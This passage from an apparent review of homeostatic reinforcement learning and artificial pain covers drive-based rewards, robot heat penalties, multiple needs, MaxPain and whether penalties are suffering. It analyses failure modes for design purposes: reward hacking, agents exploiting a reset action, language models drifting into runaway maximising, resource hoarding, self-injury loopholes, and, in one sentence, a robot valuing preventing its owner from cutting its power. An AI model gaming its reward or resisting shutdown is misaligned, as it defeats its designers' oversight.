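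A designer who wants parcels delivered has to add a reward for delivering them, so it matters how much the homeostatic reward counts against it. The answer is easier to see if each step's reward is written in two parts:

r = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential, so it does not change which policy is best. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note this connection in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Only the second part, a small running penalty for deviation, affects which policies the agent prefers.

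With γ at 0.99, a robot that stays at level 80 incurs a running penalty of only 0.01 × 400 = 4 per step. Charging from 80 to 100 earns 400, but a task reward of 5 per step forever has a discounted value of 500, so the robot does better by staying at 80 and working. The shaping part makes the reward for charging look large and helps the robot learn quickly that charging is good, but it doesn't affect how much charge the robot should give up for its work.

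In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) gives each internal level a preferred range instead of a single set point. The agent adds up weighted penalties for levels outside their ranges and subtracts the total from its task reward. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for a serious internal failure. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty. The designer would need a penalty that rises very steeply as a level approaches danger, or a rule that puts safety first regardless of the task reward.

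### Acting before a need arises

Hull's theory also had trouble explaining why animals eat before they run short of energy, or why they act in ways that move them away from a set point.

Keramati and Gutkin use an experiment with alcohol to show how learning solves this problem. Alcohol lowers body temperature. Experimenters gave animals a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol. Over eight days the drop in temperature shrank, because the animals learned to warm up at the signal. On the ninth day they gave the signal without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

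In a simulation of this experiment, the agents could respond to the signal by warming up or by doing nothing. Warming up moved them away from their set point at first, but it reduced the larger deviation that followed, so they learned to do it. An ordinary value function is enough to produce this behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as another example of a useful deviation, since a higher temperature can help the body return to its normal condition sooner.

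Food takes a long time to digest, but it is rewarding almost as soon as an animal tastes it. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a meal will do to the body, and treats the estimated fall in the drive as the reward.

An experiment from 1969 supports this idea. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for a drink of water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it. For others, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, and they never switched. Both routes quenched thirst equally well, since in further tests, when the animals stopped pecking depended only on the total amount of water they had received.

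If this account is right, natural hunger and thirst reward an animal for a predicted change in its body, and the prediction can be wrong. Saccharin tastes as though it contains energy, so animals seek it out even though it does nothing for their energy levels. The advantage of rewarding the prediction is that the reward arrives soon enough for the animal to tell which action led to it.

### Levels that fall by themselves

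Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that had to discover which levels were dangerous. Its level started 30 units from the set point, and the agent could move it up or down by one unit at each step. In a million steps, the level never got more than 40 units from the set point. Each move away from the set point brought a penalty, so the agent was less likely to repeat that move when it returned to the same level. They suggest that animals could learn in this way to avoid fatal extremes without ever experiencing them.

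This works because the simulated level changes only when the agent changes it. A robot's battery, however, drains while the robot looks for its charger, and an untrained robot can run out of power before it has learned anything. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same assumption as a main weakness of the original theory. If the level doesn't change on its own, an agent needs to reach its set point only once and can then do nothing.

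In Laurençon and colleagues' version, time runs continuously and the levels drift even if the agent does nothing. Discounting depends on elapsed time rather than on the number of actions taken, as it did in the original. The agent also gets tired and has to rest. It senses how far each level is from its set point and uses neural networks to learn how its body and surroundings respond to its actions. Laurençon and colleagues showed that maximising reward still amounts to minimising deviation under these conditions, and their simulated agent learned to keep itself alive.

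Laurençon and colleagues describe an earlier design by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto that added up several drives, each weighted by a priority that could change over time. Drives whose resources were hard to find received more weight. Laurençon and colleagues left these priorities out, which makes the reward simpler, because an agent that explores can learn for itself which resources are scarce and plan accordingly. However, the agent has to survive long enough to learn this.

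Yoshida and colleagues report that simulated agents with a homeostatic reward also learned to move their whole bodies. Nobody had rewarded them for walking, but they had to move to reach food, so movement developed as a side effect of controlling their internal levels.

### Motors that heat up too slowly

Some internal levels change so slowly that rewarding them directly teaches the agent very little. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve joint motors. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. With its factory software, it overheats after about two hours of walking at one metre per second, even with no load and with charge left in the battery.

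A designer could treat motor temperature like hunger and penalise the robot when the temperature moves away from a safe level. But a training episode lasts only a few seconds, and the motors take tens of minutes to heat up. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating would eventually raise a motor's temperature by about 20 degrees, but raises it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. In a short episode, a gait that will overheat the robot therefore earns nearly the same reward as one that won't.

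Rewarding changes in temperature would also make the reward depend heavily on how warm the motors were at the start, because a given gait heats a cold motor quickly but hardly affects one already close to its final temperature. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is also based on change, so it would have the same problem.

Such rewards can be useful. Ségas and colleagues describe earlier work in which such a reward, together with temperature readings, let a similar robot carry 3 kg for 27 minutes instead of 7. The designers had to start training episodes with the motors already near their limit to get a usable signal, and the robot tended to adopt cautious postures even when its motors were cool.

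Ségas and colleagues instead rewarded the robot according to predicted motor temperatures. They used two recorded runs, each more than four hours long, to model how heat moves between the motors, the body and the air. The model's average error was below 1 °C on 21 other runs. It uses about one second of motor torques and joint speeds to calculate the temperature each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking the same way. The penalty applies to predicted temperatures above 40 °C and depends mostly on the hottest motors. The policy never receives a temperature reading.

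They also guarded against reward hacking by giving the model the robot's commanded speed instead of its actual speed. Faster movement cools the motors in the model, so the robot could otherwise presumably have reduced its penalty by moving faster than commanded.

With a 5 kg load, a robot trained without the heat penalty shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The robot trained with it walked 10 km in 174 minutes, until its battery was empty. It stood straighter, which reduced the load on its lower-leg motors, and it used 142 watts compared with the other robot's 244. These figures come from one run per robot. The room was 4 °C warmer for the robot that lasted longer, so room temperature doesn't explain its advantage. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, and without a load, the robot trained without the penalty overheated after 25 laps, while the one trained with it completed 47 on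 one battery.

The forecast accounts for only part of the improvement. In simulations with the 5 kg load, the hottest motor of the ordinary robot was on course to reach about 131 °C. A simple penalty on squared torque, which needs no model of heat, reduced this to 80 °C, and the penalty based on the forecast reduced it to 72 °C. Penalising effort solved most of the problem because effort is an early sign of heat. The forecast left a larger margin below the shutdown temperature, and it takes into account which motor is at risk. Both penalties made the robot somewhat worse at keeping to the commanded speed on stairs.

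The solution resembles the role that Keramati and Gutkin give to taste. In both cases, the agent gets its reward early, based on a prediction of the eventual effect on an internal level that changes slowly. This works as long as the prediction is accurate.

### Several needs at once

An agent with several needs has to decide which to deal with first. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a strong need reduces the reward for satisfying a weaker one. Suppose food and water both have a set point of 100, and the exponents are 6 and 3 as before. For an agent with a food level of 60, a meal worth 20 earns:

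- 1,200 if its water level is 100
- about 408 if its water level is 60
- about 101 if its water level is 40

In the last case, a drink worth 20 earns a reward of about 1,687, so the agent has good reason to drink first. If the drive were a plain sum of squared deviations, the meal would earn 1,200 no matter how thirsty the agent was. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals' needs compete in this way, such as the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

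Combining needs into one number also loses information. If a robot's drive is the plain sum of squared deviations, then deviations of 30 in charge and 40 in temperature give a drive of 2,500, and so does a deviation of 50 in charge alone. The two conditions may call for very different responses, and one may be much more dangerous, but they count as equally bad in the reward. Although the robot can still tell them apart by reading both gauges, it can't learn from the reward which one its designer would prefer.

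In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that agents need several objectives, including safety. They had earlier proposed a strict order in which the agent first brings its safety objectives up to a chosen threshold and only then tries to do as well as possible at its task. Pihlakas, who draws on their work in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), prefers softer limits that allow small sacrifices of safety but penalize larger ones increasingly heavily.

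An agent with separate objectives still has to trade them off, as a defender of a single reward could point out, because it must choose one action. A strict order of priority settles these trade-offs, but sometimes badly. A robot whose battery is one point below the threshold would refuse even the most valuable delivery. The stronger argument for separate objectives is that a designer can see how the agent is doing on each one and adjust their priorities, whereas the trade-offs in a single drive are hard to see from its exponents.

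An agent can also have a separate learner for each need. One learner estimates how each action will affect food, another does the same for water, and the agent picks the action with the best combined estimate. Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared this with a single learner trained on one combined reward. In their simulations, the separate learners coped better with changes in the environment and with a growing number of needs. Part of the benefit came from exploration, because the learner for an urgent need steered the agent towards places it would otherwise have neglected.

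Separate learners can also mislead the agent if each forecasts reward as though it alone will choose all the later actions. For example, food might be ten steps to the left and water ten steps to the right, each worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Each learner values the agent's position at about 0.35, for a total of 0.70. But the agent must visit one resource first, reaching it after ten steps and the other after thirty, so the position is worth about 0.39.

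Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that balancing several objectives is a basic skill of all animals and a major difficulty for artificial agents. They attribute the difficulty largely to the habit of expressing all goals as a single function.

### Tests of whether set points prevent runaway maximising

A set point seems to make an agent somewhat less likely to pursue one thing to extremes. An agent rewarded for every unit of food can always gain by collecting more, whereas an agent with a set point gains nothing from eating more once it reaches that level. Pihlakas argues that bounded needs lower the stakes for the agent and so weaken its incentive to take extreme actions.

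This argument holds only if the best policy for a bounded reward is moderate and the agent learns something close to that policy. The problems found in experiments so far have mostly been with the second condition.

Pihlakas tested several kinds of agent in a small grid world with 25 usable squares. In the simplest task, more food was always better. In another, the agent lost points whenever its food level was too low or too high, and a third task added a similar need for drink. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action, trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one trial. It saw its rewards during a practice episode of 400 steps, then played a test episode without seeing them. For comparison, Pihlakas included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

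| Agent | More food is always better | Food level has a healthy range | Food and drink both have healthy ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Best version of DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

*Average scores when the layout of the grid changed between episodes.*

DQN and GPT-4o-mini did as well as the hand-written rules when they had to eat as much as possible, but no better than the agent that moved at random when they had to keep a level within a range. The hand-written rules show that the second task was possible. When the layout never changed, the best version of DQN improved its score to −72.91, which is still very poor.

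An agent loses points for starving as well as for overeating, so these scores don't establish that the agents ate without limit. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one. An agent that kept overeating would probably have lost different amounts on food and drink, so it seems more likely that the model neglected both needs. The result also comes from a single trial of a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

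*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple problems that went on for many steps, including keeping one or several levels near a target and harvesting a resource that regrows. The models clearly understood the instructions and often behaved sensibly for a long time, but they tended to go wrong later. Some ignored the target and pushed a level ever higher, and some stopped balancing several goals and maximised one of them. They also started repeating patterns from their own earlier actions.

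Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that these failures resemble runaway maximising and are more than a general loss of coherence. The drift towards a single goal supports that view, although the repetition suggests that some of the trouble comes from models copying their own recent behaviour. Including bounded targets in the instructions did not keep the models' behaviour bounded over a long run.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, ran a more direct test, training agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. They received a reward for reaching the goal and a homeostatic reward, which provably could not total more than 0.75 per episode, the size of the drive at the start. In half of the runs, the agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

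The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task with a key and a locked door, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset action and 0 of 20 with it.

The best policy Metoyer found would have earned at least 1.46 in total by pressing the reset once or twice and still going to the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, nearly all of it from the needs. They kept their needs low and otherwise acted almost at random, so the limit on the reward held but did not help them learn the task.

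Losing the hints that the needs had provided can't fully explain the reset's effect. Picking up a key does earn little reward when the need to do so is already zero, but in one setting, agents with no needs at all learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset learned it in 1 of 20. A small penalty for each use of the reset made a large difference. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they learned it in all 20.

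Even without a reset action, some agents became fixed on a single need. When the needs grew quickly, by 1/30 of their range per step, 18 of 20 runs ended with an agent that repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. This kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum. When the needs grew even faster, agents that did this averaged −0.94 in a later check, while the best route to the goal earned at least 0.97 on every layout. The behavior did not occur when the needs grew slowly. It also disappeared in the second task, and in the first task when Metoyer switched off a common adjustment in the learning algorithm, so it depends on details of the task and the training.

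Together with the grid-world results, this means that a designer can't assume a moderate reward will produce moderate behaviour. Metoyer's calculations support the idea that the best policy for a bounded reward is sensible, at least in these small worlds. The agents failed because they did not find it.

### Hoarding to make a level more certain

The first part of the argument, that the best policy for a bounded need is a moderate one, also faces an objection. A set point limits how much charge a robot has reason to keep in its battery, but not how much it has reason to do to secure future charge. Similarly, storing extra food doesn't raise the drive the way overeating does.

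Suppose a robot's only charger has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure would leave the battery at 0 when its set point is 100. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a failure would produce a drive of 10,000, so the risk adds 100 to the expected drive. A spare charger that fails independently reduces this to 1, a second spare to 0.01, and a third to 0.0001. Each extra charger lowers the expected drive further, so a strict maximiser that could get chargers free would keep acquiring them.

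The gains shrink quickly, however, from 99 for the first spare to 0.99 for the second and about 0.01 for the third. If acquiring each charger reduced the robot's reward by 0.1, it would acquire two spares and stop. An agent rewarded for every unit of stored energy would have no such stopping point, because each unit would be worth as much as the one before. Bounded needs therefore weaken the incentive to hoard, and a small penalty for each acquisition can remove the rest.

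This only works if the agent's reward includes the downside of taking another charger. If the robot takes chargers that other people need, and its reward doesn't reflect their loss, even a gain of 0.01 is enough reason to take another. Spare chargers can't protect the robot against every risk. If there is a 1% chance that its owner will cut off the power to all of them, that risk adds 100 to the expected drive however many chargers the robot has. Preventing the owner from cutting the power would be worth as much to the robot as its first spare charger.

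## Pain as a penalty for damage

A robot can recover from an empty battery by recharging, but a bent joint stays bent until someone repairs it. Serious damage is also too expensive to repeat just so the robot can learn from it. Artificial pain therefore has to respond to forces and temperatures that come before serious damage, and the robot has to learn from few examples.

Ordinary pain combines several processes. When a person pricks a finger on a thorn, nerve endings called nociceptors detect the damage, a reflex pulls the hand back, and the finger hurts. The prick also acts as a penalty that makes the person reach more carefully next time. According to *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, the unpleasant emotional experience of pain evolved from older mechanisms that detect tissue damage and motivate animals to avoid it.

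People can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, 2021) discusses people with pain asymbolia, who recognise a pain but don't mind it. Some patients report the same thing after surgeons remove part of the cingulate cortex to treat severe chronic pain. Kolodny et al. also point out that neither a reflex nor learning from a penalty seems to require feeling. A self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid danger from its reward function alone. Engineers can build damage detectors, reflexes and penalties without first deciding whether a machine can suffer.

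### Turning a sensor reading into a penalty

The simplest pain signal for a robot arm is a penalty each time a joint hits the end of its range, which requires no artificial skin. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* describes the use of this penalty in a reaching task. Other robots measure the force, torque or heat of a contact.

Electronic skins can also show where contact occurs. *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin* (2025) describes an industrial arm with 2,112 pressure-sensitive points, packed more densely near the hand. A computer reads them 50 times a second. Zhenan Bao of Stanford University has developed a soft skin that converts pressure or temperature into electrical pulses whose frequency encodes the reading, much as nerves do. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare*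 (2026) reports that the skin can also drive movement directly.

Human skin has receptors for pain and tissue damage as well as for pressure and temperature, as *Tactile Robotics* (2025) notes. A pressure reading by itself doesn't tell a robot whether anything is at risk, so a designer has to choose the point at which pressure starts to count as harmful. One simple rule for a contact force F is:

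penalty = 0 if F is at or below F₀, and k(F − F₀)² if F is above it

With a threshold F₀ of 10 newtons and k at 0.01, the penalty is 0.04 for a force of 12 newtons, 1 for 20 newtons, and 9 for 40 newtons. The threshold lets the robot hold a cup without penalty. Because the penalty grows with force, the robot has a reason to slow down before an unavoidable collision, which it would not have if a bump and a crash carried the same penalty.

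A designer also has to combine the readings from many points. Adding the raw pressures could penalize leaning on a cushion more than pressing against a nail. Applying the threshold to each reading before adding them avoids this, if each point covers an area small enough to register the nail as a high local pressure.

A penalty for contact can discourage a robot from touching things at all. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addressed this by penalising impact force but also rewarding the robot when the penalty differed from what five neural networks had learned to predict. This bonus offset some of the penalty for early contacts and taught the robot which contacts would be penalised. The designers could also set how much impact the robot would tolerate. A higher tolerance made the task easier to learn but raised the average impact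 force.

All these signals measure contact, and a force reading returns to zero when the contact ends, even if the joint is now bent. To penalise lasting damage, a robot needs a running estimate of its own condition.

### A robot arm with pain reflexes

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, built a graded response to contact. They state that they model the signals that can lead to pain, not the emotional experience.

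Their design starts with an imaginary skin two centimetres thick, with three layers full of artificial neurons. An object that pushes deeper activates more of them. Each active neuron fires for a fixed time, rests, and fires again if the contact continues. The robot uses this activity to track how deep the object has gone, how fast it is moving, how much stress it causes and how often contact has recurred. It then sorts the contact into one of four classes:

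| Class | Response |
|---|---|
| No pain | Carry on with the task and compensate for the push |
| Light pain | Draw back smoothly, then return |
| Moderate pain | Draw back faster and further, and take longer to return |
| Severe pain | Stop the task and go limp, supporting only the arm's own weight |

The last response is meant to keep a damaged robot from making things worse. A robot in this state can't return to its task until a person intervenes.

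In the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a fingertip sensor on a robot arm and used its pressure and temperature readings in place of the imaginary neurons. A person pressed the sensor with a finger, and the arm responded according to the class of contact. When the sensor lightly touched a plastic cup of just-boiled water, the arm moved every joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before returning.

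The arm had no reward signal, so it learned nothing from the cup and would touch it again if its task took it there. Later work has made the reflexes finer and added learning. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) ties levels of pain to particular joint movements on a skin-covered arm. At the level where the reflex begins, the elbow bends about 2.3 degrees and the shoulder moves about 1.9 degrees. The paper also cites electronic skins that process touch locally with transistors that imitate synapses, and spiking neural networks that let robots learn pain associations and predict injury.

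A reflex is useful even in a robot that learns, because it works from the start. Lee and Seymour, in *Decision-making in brains and robots*, describe the brain as combining inborn reactions with habits and deliberate planning, and argue that the inborn reactions protect an animal before it has had time to learn much. But *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* simulates an agent whose inborn tendency to withdraw sometimes conflicts with the moves that lead to its goal. The model adjusts the strength of this tendency as the agent learns, because a fixed strength forces a choice between safety and speed.

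### Learning what to seek and what to avoid

In most learning robots, pain is just a negative number that the designer adds to the other rewards. Brains may work differently, since Lee and Seymour cite evidence of separate systems for reward and punishment. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, asked whether this separation has any advantage for a machine. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns two sets of values:

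Q⁺(s, a) = r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a) = r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The positive part of the reward is r⁺ and the negative part is r⁻. The first line assumes the agent will take the best next action, as ordinary Q-learning does, and the second assumes it will take the worst.

Suppose a hallway ends at an open stairwell, a fall ends the run with a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. An ordinary learner gives the step over the edge a value of −1 but gives the square at the edge a value of 0, because the best action there is to step back. These values don't steer the robot away from the edge, even though a robot that is still exploring sometimes moves at random and could fall. MaxPain's punishment values are −0.9 for stepping onto the square at the edge and −0.81 for stepping onto the one before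 it. The penalty therefore extends to squares near the edge, which makes the robot keep its distance.

The agent chooses its actions by weighing both sets of values. A robot that gives the punishment values too much weight may never pass the stairwell to reach a charger on the other side, because it treats the worst possible move as likely.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They reported much better early exploration and learning, and safer behaviour.

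Later versions used neural networks and applied the method to robot navigation. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, review these and identify a weakness, which is that the two learners affect each other only when the agent picks an action. In their version, each learner also takes account of the other while it learns. The goal-seeking learner maximises

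r⁺ − (1/η) × D

at each step, where D measures how far its action probabilities depart from those of the pain-avoiding policy, and η sets how much departures matter. With a small η, the goal-seeking policy becomes more cautious.

Early in training, this coupling kept the learners from discovering dangers, because each learner's overconfident policy influenced the other. Agents took risky shortcuts past obstacles. Wang and Uchibe fixed this by adding some randomness to each policy before the other learner used it.

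A learner that is good at avoiding pain gets little data for learning its punishment values. A robot that rarely hits walls, for example, collects few examples of collisions. Wang and Uchibe stored experience in two separate collections and trained the punishment learner on the one for moves typical of a policy that heads towards pain. In their grid worlds, agents with two collections learned faster and collided less.

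The next experiment tested a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner in three mazes. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for a collision. Results were averaged over five runs of each method. A standard learner with a single reward took the longest routes and hit walls most often. An earlier version of MaxPain took efficient routes, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The new version had steadier collision rates and comparable routes, though it learned somewhat more slowly at the start.

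A single-reward learner that averaged over its possible next actions, instead of assuming it would take the best one, also had far fewer collisions than the standard learner, although its routes were longer than those of the MaxPain versions. Some of the benefit of separate punishment values may therefore come from not assuming that the agent will always act perfectly. The comparison also slightly favoured the new method, because Wang and Uchibe tuned two of its settings for this experiment but took the best settings for the older methods from previous work.

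A robot can also learn to anticipate collisions. A 2018 benchmark called robot dodge ball tested this with moving objects. The robot combined camera images with readings from its internal sensors to predict harmful contact. Its rewards came from such internal signals instead of a function an expert had written for each environment.

### An agent that infers its own pain

The agent in Petrowski and Gašić's *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) had no damage sensor and had to infer whether it was in pain. It moved on a 7×7 grid and scored a point for every step it spent on a square with food. In the harder version, it ran for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps.

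At each step, the agent calculated a score called happiness. In some versions, happiness depended only on food. In others, it depended on how the food reward compared with the agent's expectations or with a fixed standard. A negative score counted as a noxious sign, and any other score as a harmless one. A hidden Markov model, which estimates a hidden condition from a series of signs, turned these into a probability of being in pain. The agent's reward was then

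happiness − w × probability of pain

where w is a weight. Petrowski and Gašić compared two models of pain. In the normal one, pain usually ends quickly, and a noxious sign has an 80% chance of appearing during pain and a 10% chance otherwise. In the chronic one, pain tends to persist, and a noxious sign has a 60% chance of appearing in either condition. They searched 312,130 reward functions for the best agent of each kind and ran every agent 300 times.

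| What happiness depends on | No pain term | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,586.5 | 3,101.8 | 4,142.5 |
| Food compared with expectations | 2,371.0 | 3,896.3 | 4,197.7 |

*Average number of steps spent on food, out of 5,000, when the food moved.*

The improvements are large, but the agent's inferences about pain can't explain most of them. In the chronic model, noxious signs are equally common with and without pain, so the estimated probability of pain stays at about 78% whatever happens. In the food-only version, happiness is never negative, so the agent with normal pain never sees a noxious sign and its estimate settles at about 5%. For all three of these agents, the "pain" is practically a constant deduction from every reward.

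The best food-only agent with chronic pain shows how such a deduction can help. Its weights added 0.7 for food and subtracted about 0.7 for pain, so its reward was roughly 0 on the food and −0.7 everywhere else. If its value estimates started at zero, as is usual, every action that failed to lead to food soon looked worse than one it hadn't tried. When the food moved, the reward for staying in the old corner fell to about −0.7 per step, so the agent soon left. The best agent without pain would have lowered its estimate of the value of staying by only about 0.9% per step.

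Petrowski and Gašić themselves liken the chronic model to a constant deduction. Another of their results supports this explanation. When happiness was only a comparison with a fixed standard, which amounts to subtracting a constant, agents scored about 2,270 out of 2,500 with or without pain in the version where the food stayed put. When happiness also took expectations into account, pain raised the score by less than 1%.

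The normal model did carry information when happiness depended on expectations, and it helped in that case. The constant deduction still did better when the food moved, but it needed careful tuning. Among agents whose happiness combined the food reward with a comparison to expectations, the worst performers also had chronic pain.

### Whether the minus sign matters

Deducting a constant from the reward at every step can change how an agent learns, but not which policy is best over a fixed lifetime. If an agent lives for exactly 5,000 steps and loses 0.7 on each, every policy's total falls by 3,500 and their ranking stays the same. Discounting changes the size of the drop, but it is still equal for every policy. For the same reason, a designer could turn all the penalties into positive rewards by adding a large enough constant at every step, without changing which policy is best.

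Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the agent's best choice if the agent can end the episode. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step gives a reward of −1, and finishing adds 5 on the last step. Without discounting, the total is −10 + 5 = −5, so an agent that can stop immediately for a total of 0 does better to stop. If the designer adds 1 to every step, finishing gives a total of 5 and stopping still gives 0, so the agent does better to finish. Adding 2 to every step creates a different problem, because an agent that can put off finishing now gains 1 for each step of delay.

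Penalties can make an agent try to escape its task, or even destroy itself if destruction ends the penalties. Designers sometimes guard against this with a much larger penalty for failure. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes a program that learned to balance a pole. It received 0 when the pole was almost upright, −1 when it tilted and −1,000 when it fell. If a fall ends the trial, then without the −1,000 penalty the program could score higher by dropping the pole immediately than by trying to keep it up.

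The zero point also matters for MaxPain, which sorts rewards by their sign. In Wang and Uchibe's mazes, adding 1 to every reward would change the reward for a collision from −0.5 to +0.5. The punishment learner would then have no negative rewards to learn from, and the robot would no longer keep a wide margin from the walls.

### Why repair should not simply earn a reward

A robot that can repair itself or drive to a workshop needs a reason to do so. Rewarding it for each repair would create the same loophole as rewarding it for each recharge. If the robot earns 1 for every unit of damage it repairs and loses nothing when it gets hurt, it can cause itself one unit of damage, repair it one step later, and gain a discounted reward of γ (for example, 0.99).

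The drive-reduction reward used for hunger removes this incentive. If the drive is the number of units of damage, the injury costs 1 and the repair earns 1 a step later, when it is worth only γ. The full cycle comes to

−1 + γ = −(1 − γ)

so the robot loses 1 − γ per unit, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The loss grows if repair takes longer. After 100 steps, the repair is worth only about 0.37, and the cycle loses 0.63.

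A loss of 0.01 is small, though, so a robot that can repair itself at once would accept a unit of damage for any benefit above 0.01. This would be sensible if repairs were free, but they use up parts and a technician's time, which the drive doesn't include. A designer has to add them separately, for example by making the penalty for an injury larger than the reward for repairing it.

The reward for repair and the penalty for injury also have to come from the same running estimate of damage. If the robot used separate counters and registered every repair but only half its injuries, each cycle of injury and repair would bring an average penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 0.99, so the robot would again gain net reward by hurting itself.

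A robot that is penalized for injury may still need to accept one sometimes, such as when a delivery robot has to scrape its side to get out of the way of a car. The penalty should make an injury worth accepting only when doing so brings some other benefit, and never just for the sake of being repaired.

### Pain as the price of acting

Kolodny and colleagues start from the fact that people also accept pain for good reasons, when another plan overrides the reflex to withdraw. Someone who spots blackberries deep in a bramble bush may push on through the thorns. Someone carrying a pot that turns out to be too hot may hold on until it is safely back on the stove, because dropping it would be worse.

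Kolodny and colleagues ask what felt pain could contribute to such decisions, since reflexes can handle withdrawal and an ordinary penalty can handle learning. They answer that pain is a penalty that competing plans must outweigh before they can control behaviour.

The idea of charging a plan for taking control comes from the biology of honest signals. A peacock's large tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health. Similarly, the charge would discourage the use of plans whose results fall short of their predictions. Each plan has an account that reflects confidence in it. The charge is the same for every plan, but a plan with a full account can bear it more easily. After the action, the plan's account grows or shrinks depending on the result.

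For example, suppose the thorns set a price of 3, and the plan to reach for the berries has 10 in its account. The plan pays 3 to take control. If the berries are good, it gets back 5 and can bid again. If they keep turning out sour and it gets back only 1 each time, its account falls to 2 after four attempts. It can no longer pay, so the person stops reaching into brambles.

Kolodny and colleagues suggest that these plans correspond to parallel loops that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia and thalamus, deeper structures involved in choosing actions. If they are right, researchers should find activity in the loops that represents a plan's remaining confidence separately from expected reward, and pain should reduce that activity.

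The theory gives pain a function beyond signalling damage, but it doesn't explain why the penalty has to hurt. A programmer could record the penalty as an ordinary number. Kolodny and colleagues admit that feeling pain isn't necessarily more effective than a direct connection that suppresses the plan responsible. They suggest that felt pain may have evolved by chance and then been hard to reverse. To explain why the penalty is felt, they rely on a separate theory that identifies feeling with certain patterns in a system's activity.

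*The value of consciousness* proposes a simpler function for feelings, which is to signal roughly how good or bad a state is for survival and reproduction. This describes a proxy reward well, but the proposal runs into the same difficulty, since a reward signal in a program also does this job.

### Whether a penalty is suffering

The pole-balancing program that Tomasik describes never receives a positive reward, and it goes through hundreds of rounds of penalties in a few seconds. If a negative reward were enough for suffering, the program would suffer a great deal. Tomasik first describes it as a small animal that a scientist is punishing, then explains that the "animal" is a box in a simulation and that readers were imagining thoughts and reactions the program doesn't have.

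The sign of a reward is poor evidence of whether a program suffers. In trials of fixed length, a designer could make every reward positive by adding 1,000 to each, and the best behaviour would stay the same. It would be odd if this ended any suffering in the program. The size of the rewards is equally poor evidence, because multiplying them all by 1,000 does not change the agent's preferences. Rewards do show which outcomes training favours, and by how much relative to each other.

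Tomasik therefore thinks that happiness and suffering depend on everything a signal does in the agent. In people, pain changes attention, memory, mood and plans. People with pain asymbolia still detect a painful stimulus but lack much of this reaction. On this view, asking whether a very simple learner is happy or suffering may be like asking whether a tree stump is a chair or a table. The concepts of happiness and suffering come from more complicated cases and may not fit such a learner.

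An agent with separate systems for reward and punishment, such as MaxPain, is slightly different because zero marks the boundary between the two systems. "Positive" and "negative" therefore have a clearer meaning for MaxPain than for the pole-balancer. Tomasik makes a similar point about animals, in which some receptors signal only bad things and others usually signal good things. But a separate punishment system could presumably run without feeling, just as a reflex can.

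Tomasik thinks simple artificial learners matter morally to a very small degree, probably less than insects do, but that their total moral weight could become significant if people run enormous numbers of them or connect them to more sophisticated minds. This depends on his view that consciousness comes in degrees and that even simple programs have a trace of it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires much more than a learning rule would give the pole-balancer no moral weight.

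## Fear as a penalty for approaching danger

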